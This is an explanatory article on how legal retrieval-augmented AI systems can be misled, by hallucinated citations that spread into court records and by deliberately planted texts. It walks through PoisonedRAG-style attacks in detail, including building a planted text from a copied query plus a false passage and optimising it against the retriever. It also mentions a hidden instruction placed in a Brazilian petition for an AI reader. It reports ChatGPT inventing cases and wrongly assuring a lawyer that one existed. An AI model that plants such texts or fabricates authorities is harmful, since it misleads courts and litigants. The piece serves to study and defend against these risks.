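# Poisoning the rules and precedents that AI systems retrieve to justify decisions

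## How an AI system decides from retrieved rules and past cases

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents fetched for each question as well as what it learned in training. According to Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, Facebook AI researchers first described the design in 2020, and it suits legal work because good databases of statutes, cases and regulations already exist. When the fetched documents are rules and past decisions, the system's answers state what people may do, must do or can claim, rather than reporting facts, and cite the documents as grounds. Such a system is a normative system, and each rule or past decision it cites as a ground is an authority.

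The grounds for a system's decision can be bad because of poisoning, an attack in which someone adds or alters stored texts to get a particular answer from the system later. They can also be bad without an attacker, as when a language model invents a court decision and a lawyer files it unchecked. The losing party may not be able to tell which happened, but because the causes differ, a defence against one can be useless against the other.

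### A deposit dispute, from filing to draft

Suppose a tenant leaves a flat after four years and the landlord keeps the €900 deposit to repaint scuffed walls. The tenant complains to a tribunal that drafts its decisions with an AI system. (The law in this example is imaginary.) The complaint, the landlord's reply, the lease, the photographs and the painter's invoice form the case file, which is the description, arguments and documents that the parties submit for this decision. The system condenses the file into a search query, such as "tenant's deposit withheld for worn paint". The parties have some influence over this query, because if the landlord's reply repeatedly calls the scuffs "damage", the query may well use that word too.

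The tribunal's rules and past decisions sit in a precedent database. Software has converted each of them into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The query goes through the same conversion. Then the retriever, the component that ranks stored texts by relevance to the query and passes on the best few, compares the lists. A common measure treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them:

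similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (length of q × length of d)

The product q · d comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If both arrows have length 1, dividing by their lengths changes nothing. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

In a simplified example, each embedding has only three numbers. The first is high for texts about deposits, the second for texts about wear and damage, and the third for texts about noise. The query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

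| Stored text | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Past decision: scuffed paint is ordinary wear, and the tenant does not pay for it | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Rule for shops and offices: the landlord may deduct redecoration from the deposit | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 |
| Rule for homes: the landlord must return the deposit within 30 days | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Past decision on a noisy neighbour who damaged a wall | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 |

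The model receives only the k highest-ranked texts, called the top-k. With k = 2, it gets the past decision on scuffed paint and the rule for shops and offices, but not the rule for homes, which governs this tenancy. This happens without any malfunction, because the dispute is about a deposit and paint, the commercial rule covers deposits and redecoration, and the ranking calculation does not include the type of building. Raising k to 3 adds the rule for homes but does not remove the commercial rule.

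Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers without clear labels, and many systems combine them with older methods. In *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a current type of pipeline to test attacks on. It ranks texts once by shared keywords and once by embeddings, then merges the two lists by position, so a text near the top of both lists ranks above one that is first in only one. The pipeline then rescores and reorders the best 100 texts and passes five documents to the model that writes the answer. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or DeepSeek-V4-Pro as that model.

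An attacker only has to fill some of the five retrieved places with planted texts, even though the database may hold millions. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) summarises one such attack, PoisonedRAG, which needed just five planted texts in a collection of that size.

In the last step, software pastes the top-k texts into the prompt beside the query, and the model writes a draft decision with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam, and using a model without retrieval to a closed-book one. In the deposit case, the draft might order the landlord to repay €900 and cite the decision on scuffed paint, or it might let the landlord keep the money and cite the commercial rule, quoted word for word. Either draft would look properly sourced. A citation also doesn't always show where a sentence came from. Magesh and colleagues suspected that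 one commercial tool wrote its statements first and attached the citations in a second pass.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) starts from a simple picture of judging, in which a judge gives reasons and those reasons become material for whoever decides the next case. If the tribunal stores its finished decisions in the same database, the draft's mistake about shops and homes can appear among the top-k results retrieved for a case next year, this time under the tribunal's own name.

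### Accurate text, wrong ground

A question of fact can be answered from any accurate record. If a user asks for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, an example that Magesh and colleagues use, the retriever finds the case record and the model copies the date. A question about what a landlord owes is harder because an accurate text may not apply. The rule for shops and offices is genuine, in force and correctly transcribed, but it does not justify keeping a residential deposit.

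A rule or past case has an issuer, a rank, a scope and a current status, and a mistake about any of these can make it a bad basis for a decision. When Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in spring 2024, the tools made mistakes about all four, although nobody had tampered with the databases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and at least one vendor has since replaced the version tested.

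The issuer is whoever established the text, such as a legislature, a court, an agency or a company's policy team. Identifying the issuer is harder than it sounds, because judicial opinions spend pages on what the parties said and did. Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising users' full intellectual property rights in what they made or owned in the online game Second Life. The court was only describing a policy that the company behind the game had announced.

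When two authorities conflict, the higher-ranked one prevails. Caputo adopts an old definition of a precedent as an earlier case that may be "taken as an example or rule for subsequent cases". In common-law countries, a precedent binds lower courts and also, though not absolutely, the court that issued it. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska court had not cited the decision.

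The scope of a rule is the set of situations to which it applies by its own terms. Fan and colleagues put the test in one line:

Applicable(r, T) ≡ σ(r) covers scope(T)

Here T is the task, r the rule and σ(r) the rule's documented scope. In the tenant's case, T concerns a home and σ(r) covers only shops and offices, so the rule is not applicable, whatever result it would give on the facts. Fan and colleagues add that permission to rely on a source does not widen the scope of the rules in it, so the tribunal may be wrong to apply this rule even if it is right to trust its statute book.

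Status is the attribute that changes after publication, when a legislature amends a rule or a higher court overrules a decision. Asked about abortion law, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited another case that described *Casey*. That case was real and had never been overturned, so checking its status would not have revealed the error.

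Similarity scores carry little information about a text's issuer, rank, status or scope. Magesh and colleagues note that the governing rule varies with place, period and special conditions, while most retrievers select texts by similarity. They also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool returned a real court order by someone else, probably because the order contains the word "judge" nine times and one of the parties was named William Luther. Designers can store issuer, rank and status as separate fields and filter on them before ranking. But someone has to fill in the fields correctly for every text, and scope is hard to store as a field because it may depend on a subordinate clause.

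### Who decides, and who may add texts

A lawyer decides what to do with a legal research tool's output and a judge decides the case, so two trained people have a chance to catch a bad citation. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also control which texts their tools retrieve, so an outsider cannot simply upload one. Lexis+ AI has access to LexisNexis's whole repository of cases, codes, agency decisions and commentary, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research draws on Westlaw's cases, statutes and editorial notes. Thomson Reuters limits a third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, to guidance from more than 650 attorney editors. Private collections are less tightly controlled. Johnston mentions that the startup Harvey connects RAG to law firms' own databases. Anyone whose memos a firm keeps there is in effect adding to what the tool can retrieve.

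Court drafting assistants sit closer to the decision. Brazilian courts use more than 170 AI tools by the count of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. One of them is Galileu, which TRT4, a regional labour court in southern Brazil, developed, and which all the country's labour courts now use according to Marques, in *Prompt injection*. An inventory of labour-court AI, TRT14's *Relatório Executivo* (2025), lists Galileu as a working tool that reads filings and helps to produce draft decisions. (It has company: OECD's *GaIA* (2026) describes a similar assistant for appellate judges and their staff in Porto Velho.)

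TRT4's training notices indicate what goes into a Galileu draft. For one class of appeal, TRT4's *Webinário Galileu* (2026) covers an analysis of the grounds of appeal and a summary of the decision under appeal, supported by standard texts and a case-law search. Participants also learn to add texts to a bank of models in Pangea, a companion system whose full name, in a notice from TRT4 (2025), translates as "Pangea – Qualified Precedents". Judges, staff and interns may all attend. An earlier course, TRT4's *Treinamento Galileu 2º Grau* (2026), also teaches how to add material to the system and stresses that human review is mandatory. The ability to add texts therefore appears to extend well beyond judges.

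The judge formally makes the decision. TRT4's *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026), the minutes of a May meeting, records a low-risk rating for Galileu. For the production of supporting texts, the rating assumes that the judge supervises the work and produces the final version. The same committee rated Chat-JT, a chatbot for the labour courts, as high risk because of its free conversational interface. Another high-risk use is reaching a conclusion about how a rule or precedent applies to concrete facts. A persuasive draft with citations comes close to doing this, so the low rating depends heavily on how carefully a busy judge reads. The National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), the framework for these ratings, forbids tools that rule out human review. It also calls for the data used in court AI to come from secure, traceable and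 auditable sources.

Many normative systems apply rules that did not come from a court. Fan and colleagues mention rules for classifying products in a catalogue and labelling posts on a forum. Patil writes about US federal agencies, whose systems answer questions about tax, benefits and legal rights. These answers may reach the people they affect without a professional reviewing them, and a citizen who gets a wrong answer about eligibility may not apply. The agency or company owns the rules, but it does not always write everything in the database. Patil's trust scale runs from 1.0 for the Federal Register and the US Code down to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned or legacy content. Such a scale is useful only when more and less trusted texts are in the same collection.

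Some researchers want to go further and let precedents shape how AI models behave in general. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose storing questions that people might ask an AI system, each with judgments about which kind of answer is appropriate. A model facing a new question would use the stored cases to adapt its answer. For legal advice, they gathered 33 starting cases, many from a Reddit forum. In six online workshops, twenty legal experts named the details that matter, such as whether a game company's users include children. GPT-4 then writes variants that change those details, and crowd workers correct the variants and rate possible answers for appropriateness and harm.

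In this design the model decides by answering the user directly. The contributors include the researchers, the experts, another model and paid members of the public. The proposal includes this range of contributors because it aims to reflect values beyond a laboratory's own, but this also gives a poisoner more ways in than a legal publisher would. Caputo, who has since started working with the same group at the University of Washington, argues that models interpreting rules and choosing among outcomes are already acting much like judges. He points to another paper by two members of the group, *Case Law Grounding*, which uses precedents to align decisions by both people and AI.

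### Where an attacker can get in

The deposit dispute offers an attacker four openings, and the price of entry varies a lot between them.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | In the deposit dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Adds a false authority or alters a genuine one | Write access, direct or through a source that the system indexes | A clerk who favours the landlord stores a decision that no tribunal ever gave |
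| Ranking | Words a text so that it enters the top-k for a chosen question | Write access, plus knowledge of the retriever or a fair imitation of it | The clerk fills the false decision with talk of deposits and worn paint |
| Citation | Attaches a false reading to a genuine authority | Write access for a summary or commentary, or the right to file a brief | The landlord's brief cites the scuffed-paint decision for the opposite result |
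| Case file | Slants the facts, or addresses the AI system directly | Only the right to file a document | The landlord's reply contains text that people cannot see and software can |

Many kinds of people can write to the collection. Patil's weakest attacker has no credentials and adds a text as anyone might, by submitting a public comment. The next one forges an official signature. A stronger attacker is an insider with valid credentials, who may only change a figure from $15,000 to $15,500. Provenance, a checkable record of who issued a text and whether it has been changed since, exposes the forger but not the insider, because the insider's credentials are valid.

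An attacker can succeed without knowing exactly how the target's retriever works. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controls only the inserted documents and gets no replies from the target while writing them. A substitute system is enough, built from a keyword search, a small reranking model, and Qwen3.6-27B in place of the target's own model. But the attacker starts with the exact question and the texts that an untouched system would retrieve for it, which is more than many outsiders would have.

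A citation can be wrong even without an attacker. A hallucinated citation is a false reference, quotation or holding that a language model produces without intent to deceive. It may look just like a deliberate misreading, and readers can distinguish the two only by checking the document's history.

The case file is the hardest entry point to secure. Patil's formal description of a RAG system has four parts (the knowledge base, the embedding function, the retriever and the generator). The query, which carries the case file, comes from outside all four, so a check on stored documents doesn't cover it. A tribunal can keep outsiders from changing its precedent database, but it cannot refuse the parties' filings. Marques reports that two lawyers in the Brazilian state of Pará needed only that access to put a hidden instruction (text addressed to an AI reader and concealed from human ones) into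 a labour petition.

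## How false authorities enter the record

An invented case can get from a lawyer's brief into a precedent database without anyone tampering with it. A judge copies the brief into an order, or reprints the invented case while punishing the lawyer who cited it, and legal publishers then collect what judges publish. Court records since 2023 document each of these steps. Most of the false authorities began accidentally, as hallucinated citations, although some of the lawyers lied once a court questioned them.

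### From a chatbot to Westlaw

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca responded that he had missed the two-year time limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and they needed precedents to support this. The judge described how they got them in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

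Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a very good search engine. He first asked it to argue the point, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law in support, for specific holdings, and for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Because his requests described the holding he wanted, the inventions fitted his argument better than any real case did. (The same fit would probably push such a text up a retriever's ranking if it were ever stored and someone asked the same question.)

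Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the cases in it. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. The court could not find them either, so in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Until then the most useful of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had been only a name, a reference and some excerpts in a chat window. On April 25, in response to the order, the lawyers filed a document that looked like an opinion, and this document later reached the databases.

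The false decision looked real at first glance. It named three real appeals judges, although one of them sat on a different court, and it had a docket number and a page reference in the standard series of federal appeals decisions. Judge Castel checked these details.

| Detail in the invented opinion | What is really there |
|---|---|
| Its own docket number, 18-13694 | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
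| Its own reference, 925 F.3d 1339 | *J.D. v. Azar* |
| "Holliday", 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |
| "Gen. Wire Spring", 556 F.2d 713 | *United States v. Clerkley* |
| "Zaunbrecher", 772 F.3d 1278 | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* |

The last three rows are cases that *Varghese* cites, and they are also invented. The opinion also cites several real decisions, with correct names and references, for points that do not appear in them. Anyone who read it through would have become suspicious, because it opens with a claim over one man's death, turns into a claim by another man who missed a flight because of overbooking, and stops without a conclusion. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

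Schwartz did eventually ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It told him that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an opinion the model had invented. He found bad faith, though not that the lawyers had set out to invent cases. In LoDuca's case the bad faith began with the first brief, which he signed without checking any of the law it stated. It continued after Avianca questioned the cases. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. LoDuca swore to an affidavit he had no basis for, and got extra time to file it by falsely claiming to be on holiday. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

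Castel's order discusses the invented cases by name and attaches *Varghese* as an appendix, watermarked to show that it should not be cited. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian who was repeatedly checking Westlaw and Lexis at the time reports that both services at first included the full text of the invented opinion and added live hyperlinks to the citations inside it. For a few days, *Varghese* could be found on both services, more or less as ChatGPT had claimed.

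The publishers had added the appendix as part of a genuine opinion by a federal judge, with no attacker involved. A watermark that is obvious on the page may disappear or become a stray line when software extracts the text. Live links make things worse, because a link built from a volume and page number leads to whatever is printed there. A reader who clicked on "Holliday" and landed on *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* might have assumed that "Holliday" was a real case with a mistyped citation. UNC Law Library reports that both services have since occasionally linked an invented case to the real one at the same reference.

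Within days, both publishers replaced the text of the invented opinion with an image and added disclaimers. People can still read the opinion, but search engines and embedding models that work on text cannot index it. The fix fails if someone runs the image through text-recognition software, which is now a routine step in preparing documents for AI systems.

By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. The only other court to have cited *Varghese* was the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which mentioned it in 2026 while disciplining a lawyer and explaining the danger of invented cases. Neither service links the name *Varghese* to anything, and the editors seem to have contained the damage.

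The single citation is weak evidence about less famous fake cases, however, because *Varghese* was the best known in the country, had a warning printed across it and dealt with a question that rarely comes up. Few lawyers would have cited it even if the publishers had done nothing. An invented decision on a common issue, such as tenancy deposits, would have more chances to be cited, and no librarian would be watching for it.

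Castel gave a small example of how easily this happens. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm filed a brief about the invented cases, and its table of authorities listed three of them among the real ones. The lawyers caught the mistake and promptly corrected it.

### From a brief to a judge's order

In *Mata*, the judge knew the cases were false when he printed them. An invented case does more harm when a judge relies on it, which can easily happen in the many American state courts where judges commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders. *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes this practice. Its author thought American courts had probably received hundreds of filings with hallucinated citations by then, but this was the first time he had seen a court note that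 a judge's own order contained some.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a trial court order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband, who obtained a divorce after serving her by publication, meaning through a public notice instead of papers delivered to her. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her, and the court refused. The Court of Appeals traced both nonexistent cases to an earlier filing by the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who also appears to have prepared the order. That filing cited seven cases, none of which seems to exist.

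Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Lynch's brief did not address the point. Of its fifteen citations, seven were to fictitious cases and four were to real cases about something else. Lynch used one of the fictitious cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal. In June 2025 the appeal judges vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed. They made no finding about who or what had put the two cases into the order, and said they could only speculate that AI had written the brief. This was therefore probably an accident, but nothing in the record settles the question.

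The order came close to surviving the appeal because, as the judgment notes, Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law and leaves its factual findings alone. The two invented cases rebutted that presumption because they were cited in the order itself, but only someone who looked them up could tell they were invented. If Shahid's lawyer had not done so, the presumption would probably have protected the order.

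Less than a year later, the state's highest court faced a similar problem in a murder case. Land (2026) wrote in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had cited non-existent cases in a brief opposing a new trial for Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years. Leslie then prepared most of the trial court's order denying Payne's request. At the high court's hearing, Chief Justice Nels Peterson counted at least five citations to cases that do not exist and at least five more to cases that do not support the points they were cited for, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026).

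Law & Crime reports that Leslie's proposal was 37 pages long and the judge's final order was 33. Someone had evidently revised the text, but the false citations remained. A person can edit a draft for length or wording without opening the cases it cites, so a court that treats human revision as a safeguard may be relying on revision that didn't check the citations.

Leslie admitted using AI to draft the order and the state's reply briefs, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*, and identified twelve further AI-generated citations that nobody had verified and that did not support her points. The Supreme Court of Georgia suspended her from practising before it for six months and vacated the order. It also complained that the affair had kept it from deciding Payne's appeal. The trial court had to write a new order, and Court TV's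 *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* adds that the justices barred lawyers for either side from preparing it, which prevents false citations from entering the new order through a lawyer's draft.

A judge who drafts his own orders can be misled too. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, the court appointed a special master, an outside person with some of a judge's powers, to handle part of the dispute. *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that he received a ten-page brief in which nine of the 27 citations were flawed and at least two of the cases did not exist. After he raised errors, the lawyers filed a revised version that still contained several bogus citations. One of the lawyers had made an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini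 and forwarded it to colleagues without mentioning AI. CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision are professional legal products, though nobody has said publicly which tool produced which error.

The special master, Michael Wilner, wrote in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He looked up the decisions it cited to learn more about them and found that they did not exist. He wrote that he had come close to including them in a judicial order. A busy judge, or a drafting assistant that pastes in whatever a party has cited, may not take enough interest in the argument to look them up.

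### When the decision-maker's own side supplies the error

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after the parties pointed out serious errors in them. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, both judges traced the errors to their staff's use of AI. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual checks. No lawyer had supplied the false material, so a rule about lawyers' filings would not have stopped it.

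In Brazil, the National Council of Justice opened an inquiry in 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling attributed non-existent precedents to one of the country's highest courts. The judge blamed a staff member who had used ChatGPT. In India, a bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal in Bengaluru decided a case in December 2024 partly on judgments that did not exist, and withdrew its order soon after.

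In England the false authority appeared one stage earlier, in a Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutor's reasons for continuing a case against a child. The child's side challenged that decision in the High Court. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 authority, *R v J*. Everyone now agrees that no such case exists. The prosecutor said in October 2026 that she had cited it in error and had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* are not in *JTB* either.

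The judges called this unsatisfactory but held that it made no difference. They saw the issue as whether any principle in the record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, and they had already rejected those criticisms. They did not explain how the citation got into the record. The CPS had admitted in July to putting AI-hallucinated cases before the same court in an extradition matter, but that admission does not establish where *R v J* came from.

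The Georgian court held that an order citing nonexistent cases has a defect that prevents proper review, so the trial court must start again. The English judges asked whether the propositions were right, regardless of the citation attached to them. Both approaches make sense in their setting, since the High Court could test the prosecutor's principles against other law, while the Georgian judges had an order with little to review besides the false citations. But the English approach creates a problem for anyone who stores decisions as material for later ones. A decision can stand with its invented citation still in the file, and a later reader has to find the High Court's judgment to learn that *R v J* is not a real case.

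### From one decision to the next

In the imaginary deposit dispute, suppose the landlord's lawyer asks a chatbot for help, and it invents a past ruling that tenants must always pay for repainting after four years. The lawyer cites the ruling in good faith, the AI system repeats it in its draft, and the judge signs the draft. Like the mistake about shops and homes, the invented ruling can then come back next year inside a stored decision.

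The tribunal stored a genuine decision, with a real date and a real judge, that contains the invented rule. The invented case itself never entered the database. A checker who asks whether each retrieved decision exists will find that they all do, and will discover the problem only by following the citations inside the decision. By the third round even that may fail, because the new draft can cite last year's decision alone and omit the invented case. The rule would then appear to come from a genuine decision made a year earlier.

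Appeal courts can correct such orders, as happened in Georgia, but the correction has to reach every copy. A database that took in Shahid's order before June 2025 would show it as good law until somebody updated its status. The corrective judgment can also spread the false claim, because it has to describe it. The Court of Appeals of Georgia quoted the passage from Lynch's brief that cites the non-existent *Johnson v. Johnson* as awarding legal fees to the winner of a divorce appeal, and only afterwards wrote that it could not find the case. Many RAG systems split long documents into passages and embed each one separately. If a split separates the quotation from the court's correction, the retriever can return the false holding under the name of a real appeal court, without the correction.

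The best evidence on how much it matters which sources are easiest to find concerns human judges and Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had law students write more than 150 new Wikipedia articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions. They published a randomly chosen half, held back the rest, and counted how often Irish judges cited the decisions in each group. They chose at random because important decisions attract both articles and citations, so simply comparing cases with and without a Wikipedia page would prove little.

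A public article about a decision increased citations of it by more than 20%. The increase came mainly from the High Court, where judges hear cases at first instance, and was largely absent in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. The judgments also contained traces of the articles' wording. One plausible explanation is that busier judges, or the lawyers and assistants who prepare material for them, use the summary that is easiest to find.

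The experiment showed that a person with no standing in the legal system can change which precedents courts rely on by making some easier to find. An AI system with a top-k of five depends on ease of finding far more strictly than a judge does, because it receives only the five highest-ranked texts. The experiment did not test whether judges would accept a false account, because the students wrote about real decisions and tried to describe them accurately.

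### Forgery on purpose

No court in the cases above found that someone had deliberately planted an invented precedent in a legal database. The closest deliberate conduct is forging court orders, which predates language models. Castel discussed two examples when he considered whether Mata's lawyers had committed a crime. In one, a lawyer circulated a forged order under a magistrate judge's name, and his opponent withdrew an application to an appeal court because of it. In the other, a man received 15 months in prison for using counterfeit orders with appeal judges' forged signatures.

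American federal law makes it a crime to forge a judge's signature or a court's seal. The opinions that ChatGPT invented had neither, so Judge Castel concluded that the lawyers had not broken that law, though he thought their conduct raised similar concerns. The law might not cover a planted precedent for the same reason. Decisions in a research database are usually plain text with a heading and a judge's typed name, so a forger would not need to imitate a signature, and readers would have none to check.

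Forgers have also targeted the systems people use to find information. Google will often remove a page from its search results if it receives a court order declaring the page defamatory. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded the blog mentioned earlier, examined orders sent to Google and other companies, and his *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021) describes dozens that were forged. Michael Arnstein, who ran a sapphire business in New York, had once won a genuine order against a critic. When more bad reviews appeared, he forged more orders by altering the first, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to nine months in prison.

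These forgers wanted to remove a text rather than plant one, but they exploited a weakness that a precedent database may share, which is that there may be no opponent to check a document when it arrives. In *Mata* and *Shahid*, the other side had a reason to look up the cases and did. A forged takedown order goes to a company employee who handles many such requests, and the author of the targeted page may not hear of it until the page has vanished from the search results. Similarly, a text quietly added to a tribunal's database has no opponent until the system cites it against someone, and that person may have no lawyer to look it up.

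## How a planted text gets retrieved

A false decision in a tribunal's database has no effect until the retriever ranks it among the top k results for a case. If k is five and the database holds a million texts, the retriever returns only one text in 200,000, so an attacker who adds a text without tailoring it to be retrieved will usually fail. Researchers have found several ways to improve those odds, and the simplest requires no knowledge of the retriever.

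### Two conditions for one text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the terms that much later work uses. Their attacker picks some questions and, for each one, the answer the system should give. The attacker can add a few texts per question to the database, but cannot read the database or use the system's language model. Let D be the database, Γ the planted texts, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) the top-k texts that the retriever returns for question Q once the planted texts are in. The attacker wants to choose Γ to maximise

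(1/M) × Σ I[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The expression is the attack success rate, where M is the number of questions, Rᵢ is the attacker's chosen answer to question Qᵢ, and I[…] is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who can't see the database or the model can't directly maximise the attack's chance of success, so Zou and colleagues instead set two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k results for its question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when given only that text. Meeting the generation condition doesn't guarantee success when genuine texts are also retrieved, but it makes success more likely.

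A planted text must be similar enough to the question to be retrieved, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would be the closest match but contains no answer, while a fluent false answer may not be similar enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. To meet the second condition, GPT-4 writes a false passage of about 30 words, and the attacker checks that a model reading only that passage gives the wanted answer. Producing a passage that worked took fewer than three attempts on average.

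The other part gets the passage retrieved. In the black-box variant, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, it is simply a copy of the question. In the white-box variant the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the designers have used a public embedding model. A program then starts from the question and swaps words to solve

S = argmax Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I) )

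where I is the false passage, S′ is a candidate for the part in front of it, ⊕ joins the two, and f_Q and f_T are the functions that turn questions and texts into embeddings.

The experiments used 100 short factual questions for each of three databases, with five planted texts per question and a top-k of five. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model:

| Database | Genuine texts | Black-box success | White-box success |
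|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

The black-box attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across the eight models tested. Copying the question worked about as well as optimising against the retriever's parameters. The attack was also hard to notice from outside. In a test with 1,000 other questions, the black-box texts were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

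Zou and colleagues tested each part of the planted text alone and showed that both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, planted copies of the question filled all five places in the retrieved results but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false passages without the question filled about half the places and produced that answer 69% of the time.

These early results came from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The models (PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna) are several generations old, and five planted texts competing for five places can crowd out every genuine text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved texts, though later attacks need only a single document.

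### Why a copied question ranks so high

It's odd that a text can carry a false passage, or an irrelevant one, and still look to the retriever almost exactly like the question. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, offer an explanation. Suppose q is the question, p is whatever the attacker appends to it, and f is the embedding function. If the embeddings of q and p are nearly at right angles, then

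f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, with f(q) · v ≈ 0

The appended material shifts the embedding in a direction v that barely changes its inner product with the question's embedding. The combined text therefore scores about as well as the question would against itself.

In the deposit dispute, the query's embedding was (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose the clerk plants a text that copies the query and adds a remark about a noisy neighbour, and the text's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0.3). Its product with the query is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00, higher than the 0.96 of the genuine decision on scuffed paint. If the retriever uses the cosine instead, it divides the product by the length of the text's embedding and gets 0.958, just behind the genuine decision and ahead of the commercial rule at 0.94. The planted text reaches the top two either way.

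The genuine passages that a planted text must outrank are often much less similar to the question than in that example. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, Xian and colleagues measured an angle of about 70 degrees between medical questions and the five nearest textbook passages, a cosine of roughly 0.34. A planted text can outrank such passages without being very close to the question.

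The researchers call the attack universal because the appended material can be almost anything, but the attacker still has to know the question, or something close to it. They tested 225 combinations of medical database, retriever, question set and appended material, and counted an attack as successful if the planted text ranked first or second. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. They were at least 95% in every combination that used the set with the longest questions, which were exam problems with a full patient history, perhaps because a long question outweighs the material appended to it.

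The legal test used questions about Australian cases, such as how a 2015 decision had clarified the "reasonable grounds" for searching someone without a warrant. Across two retrievers and five kinds of appended material, planted texts reached the top two results 78% to 92% of the time. The rates were 81% to 92% when the appended material was synthetic legal text, and 78% and 82% when it was invented personal details of private individuals, which are irrelevant to any legal question.

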